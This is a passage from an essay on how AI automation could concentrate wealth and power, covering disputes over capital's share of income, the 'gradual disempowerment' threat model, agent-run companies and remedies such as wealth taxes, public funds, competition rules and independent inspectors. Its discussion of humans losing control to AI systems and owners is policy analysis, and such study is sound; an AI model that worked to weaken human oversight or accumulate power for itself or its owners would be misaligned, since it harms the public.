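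Trammell and Patel expect returns to be unequal too, which would push the figure higher. Poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in houses, which do little to help an automated economy produce more, and 42% of Americans own no shares at all. Private companies hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000, and most people can't invest in them. Today a founder without inherited money can become richer than people who inherited fortunes. That would stop once AI could found companies as well as people can, because the AI's owners would collect the gains.

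The economist Brian Albrecht disputes the most extreme version of this, in which workers' share of income falls to zero, in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). That would happen only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital keeps growing without limit. Investors will keep buying machines only if each one earns enough to cover its fall in value and provide a return. If a server loses 10% of its value a year and investors want a 5% return, it must earn 15% of its price each year. If rapid progress makes it lose 40%, it must earn 45%. The progress that allows AI to replace workers can therefore also slow the growth of capital, and owners' share might level off at 60% or 70%.

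Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a follow-up to the essay, argues that every standard model sends workers' share of income towards zero if automation goes far enough. Albrecht is mainly concerned with the years before that point. The disagreement matters less for control than for tax policy, because owners who received 70% of all income would already have much more money than they do now to buy rivals, fund campaigns and hire lobbyists.

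### When institutions no longer need people's work

Ordinary people have influence through their money, but also because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need staff. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need helps keep institutions responsive to people. As AI replaces human work and thinking, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI deliberately seizes power.

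An agent-run company could slightly increase the influence companies have over government. It pays less in wages, so the government collects less tax from workers and relies more on companies for revenue. Those companies can then ask for favourable laws, including laws that make it easier to replace more staff. None of this needs to be illegal or even unpopular. For example, a mayor who gives a large data centre a tax break may be trying to raise money for schools.

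*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments funded by oil have less reason to look after their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them, and that the same could happen to governments funded by AI. Norway weakens the comparison, since it earns a lot from oil and remains a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, which supports the paper's advice to change the tax system before people lose their bargaining power.

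In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. He argues that humans would still own the capital, AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Unless the AI's goals conflicted with its owners', the leaders of states and AI companies would probably notice that they were losing control and do something about it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by badly behaved AI.

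Formal ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how to spend the money. Similarly, a family could own a company run entirely by AI agents, receive a dividend each year and not know how to change what it does. But the history of the monarchy also supports Davidson, because English kings noticed they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war to keep it.

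*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out this kind of conflict. In these scenarios, each loss of influence leads to another, and nobody organises effective resistance. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has done, so the largest disruptions might come early. Voters could ban agents from certain jobs, or workers could strike before companies can replace them.

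Timing weakens this objection. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so they lose their force once agents can do the same jobs. People would still have votes, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out in defending its proposal for a new type of company run by AI. Trammell and Patel add that even people an economy doesn't need can have power if they are able to disrupt it. But a society that relies on the threat of disruption to share its wealth would be frightening to live in. Workers could win new rights much more easily while they still have something valuable to withhold.

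### Many small owners or a few large ones

Cheap agents could also spread control among more people. Someone with a good idea and little money could start a company without persuading investors to pay for a staff. She would answer to customers instead of a boss, and thousands of founders like her could take business from large firms. The rapid growth in one-person companies with high sales, described earlier, is consistent with this, but also with a future in which most of the money goes to people other than these founders.

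Suppose 1,000 founders each sell £100,000 of goods a year. Each pays £50,000 to advertising platforms and £30,000 to a model supplier, and keeps £20,000. The country would have 1,000 new businesses, but their founders would share £20 million while a handful of platforms and model suppliers received £80 million. If the platforms and model suppliers all raised their prices by a quarter, the founders would have nothing left.

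Several measurements together would give a better answer than the number of companies.

| What to measure | Control is spreading if | Control is concentrating if |
|---|---|---|
| Survival after five years | Many new firms last and take customers from large ones | Most fail or sell out to large firms |
| Profit after paying suppliers | Founders keep a good share | Platforms and model suppliers take nearly all of it |
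| Final owners | The number of separate owners grows with the number of firms | A few people own many firms each |
| Founders' starting wealth | Many begin with little | Most were already rich |
| Response to a price rise | Firms switch suppliers | Firms stay and pay |

Knowing who ultimately owns agent-run companies is especially important because these companies are easy to copy. Tax authorities could gather much of this information. The results might also differ by industry. Local tours could support thousands of owners, while one company with the best data could dominate insurance.

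### Ways to spread control

Governments could give more people a share of the profits. *Capital in the 22nd Century* suggests helping small investors pool their savings and making it easier for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. A public fund could also buy shares on everyone's behalf. Alaska's fund does this with part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend.

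Owning shares doesn't always give people a say in the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta while owning only about an eighth of the company, because some shares carry extra votes. A public fund with voting rights could challenge such a founder, but whoever appointed its managers would gain considerable power. Wider ownership spreads income more than control, unless small shareholders also get votes and enough information to use them.

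Taxing capital would reduce large fortunes directly. Trammell and Patel favour a tax that rises with wealth and is heaviest on large inheritances. They accept that it would slow growth and that owners could move their money abroad. If capital earns 5% a year, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one. If it earns 100%, the investor needs no more than a year. With returns that high, the tax would need international agreement, but countries would also have the most to gain by breaking it.

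Albrecht warns that taxing capital would hurt workers while companies still need them, because less investment means fewer tools and lower wages. A tax on AI use would be easier to collect from a few large suppliers, but it would raise costs for the founders who might compete with them, and companies that run their own models could avoid it. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favour a basic income paid for through taxes. That would protect people from poverty but make them dependent on a government that no longer needed their work.

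Competition policy is better suited to reducing dependence on suppliers. Regulators could require suppliers to give several months' notice before withdrawing a model, to let customers take their agents' records with them when they switch, and not to favour their own products. The notice rule would need an exception for emergency safety withdrawals, which would have covered the Fable 5 case. In *Looking back from 2041*, governments break up large companies more readily because automated firms lose less efficiency when divided. But competition would not create internal checks in firms that each have one owner and no staff.

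The law could restore some of those checks by requiring human authority over certain decisions. A company can easily evade a rule that directors must be human by appointing one in name only, and in the same story even real directors increasingly leave their work to AI. Requiring human authority would be more effective if the person who held it could see the original records, stop an order, and report wrongdoing to an outside authority without the owner being able to dismiss her.

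An independent inspector could do this for many companies. A monthly visit at £500 a day would cost £6,000 a year, which is affordable for a company with £1 million in sales but not for a hobby business like StyleFits. A sensible law would start with companies whose agents handle large sums, manage people or sell dangerous goods. The inspector wouldn't catch everything that 50 employees might notice, but she would know that the company's owner couldn't replace her with a more obedient copy.
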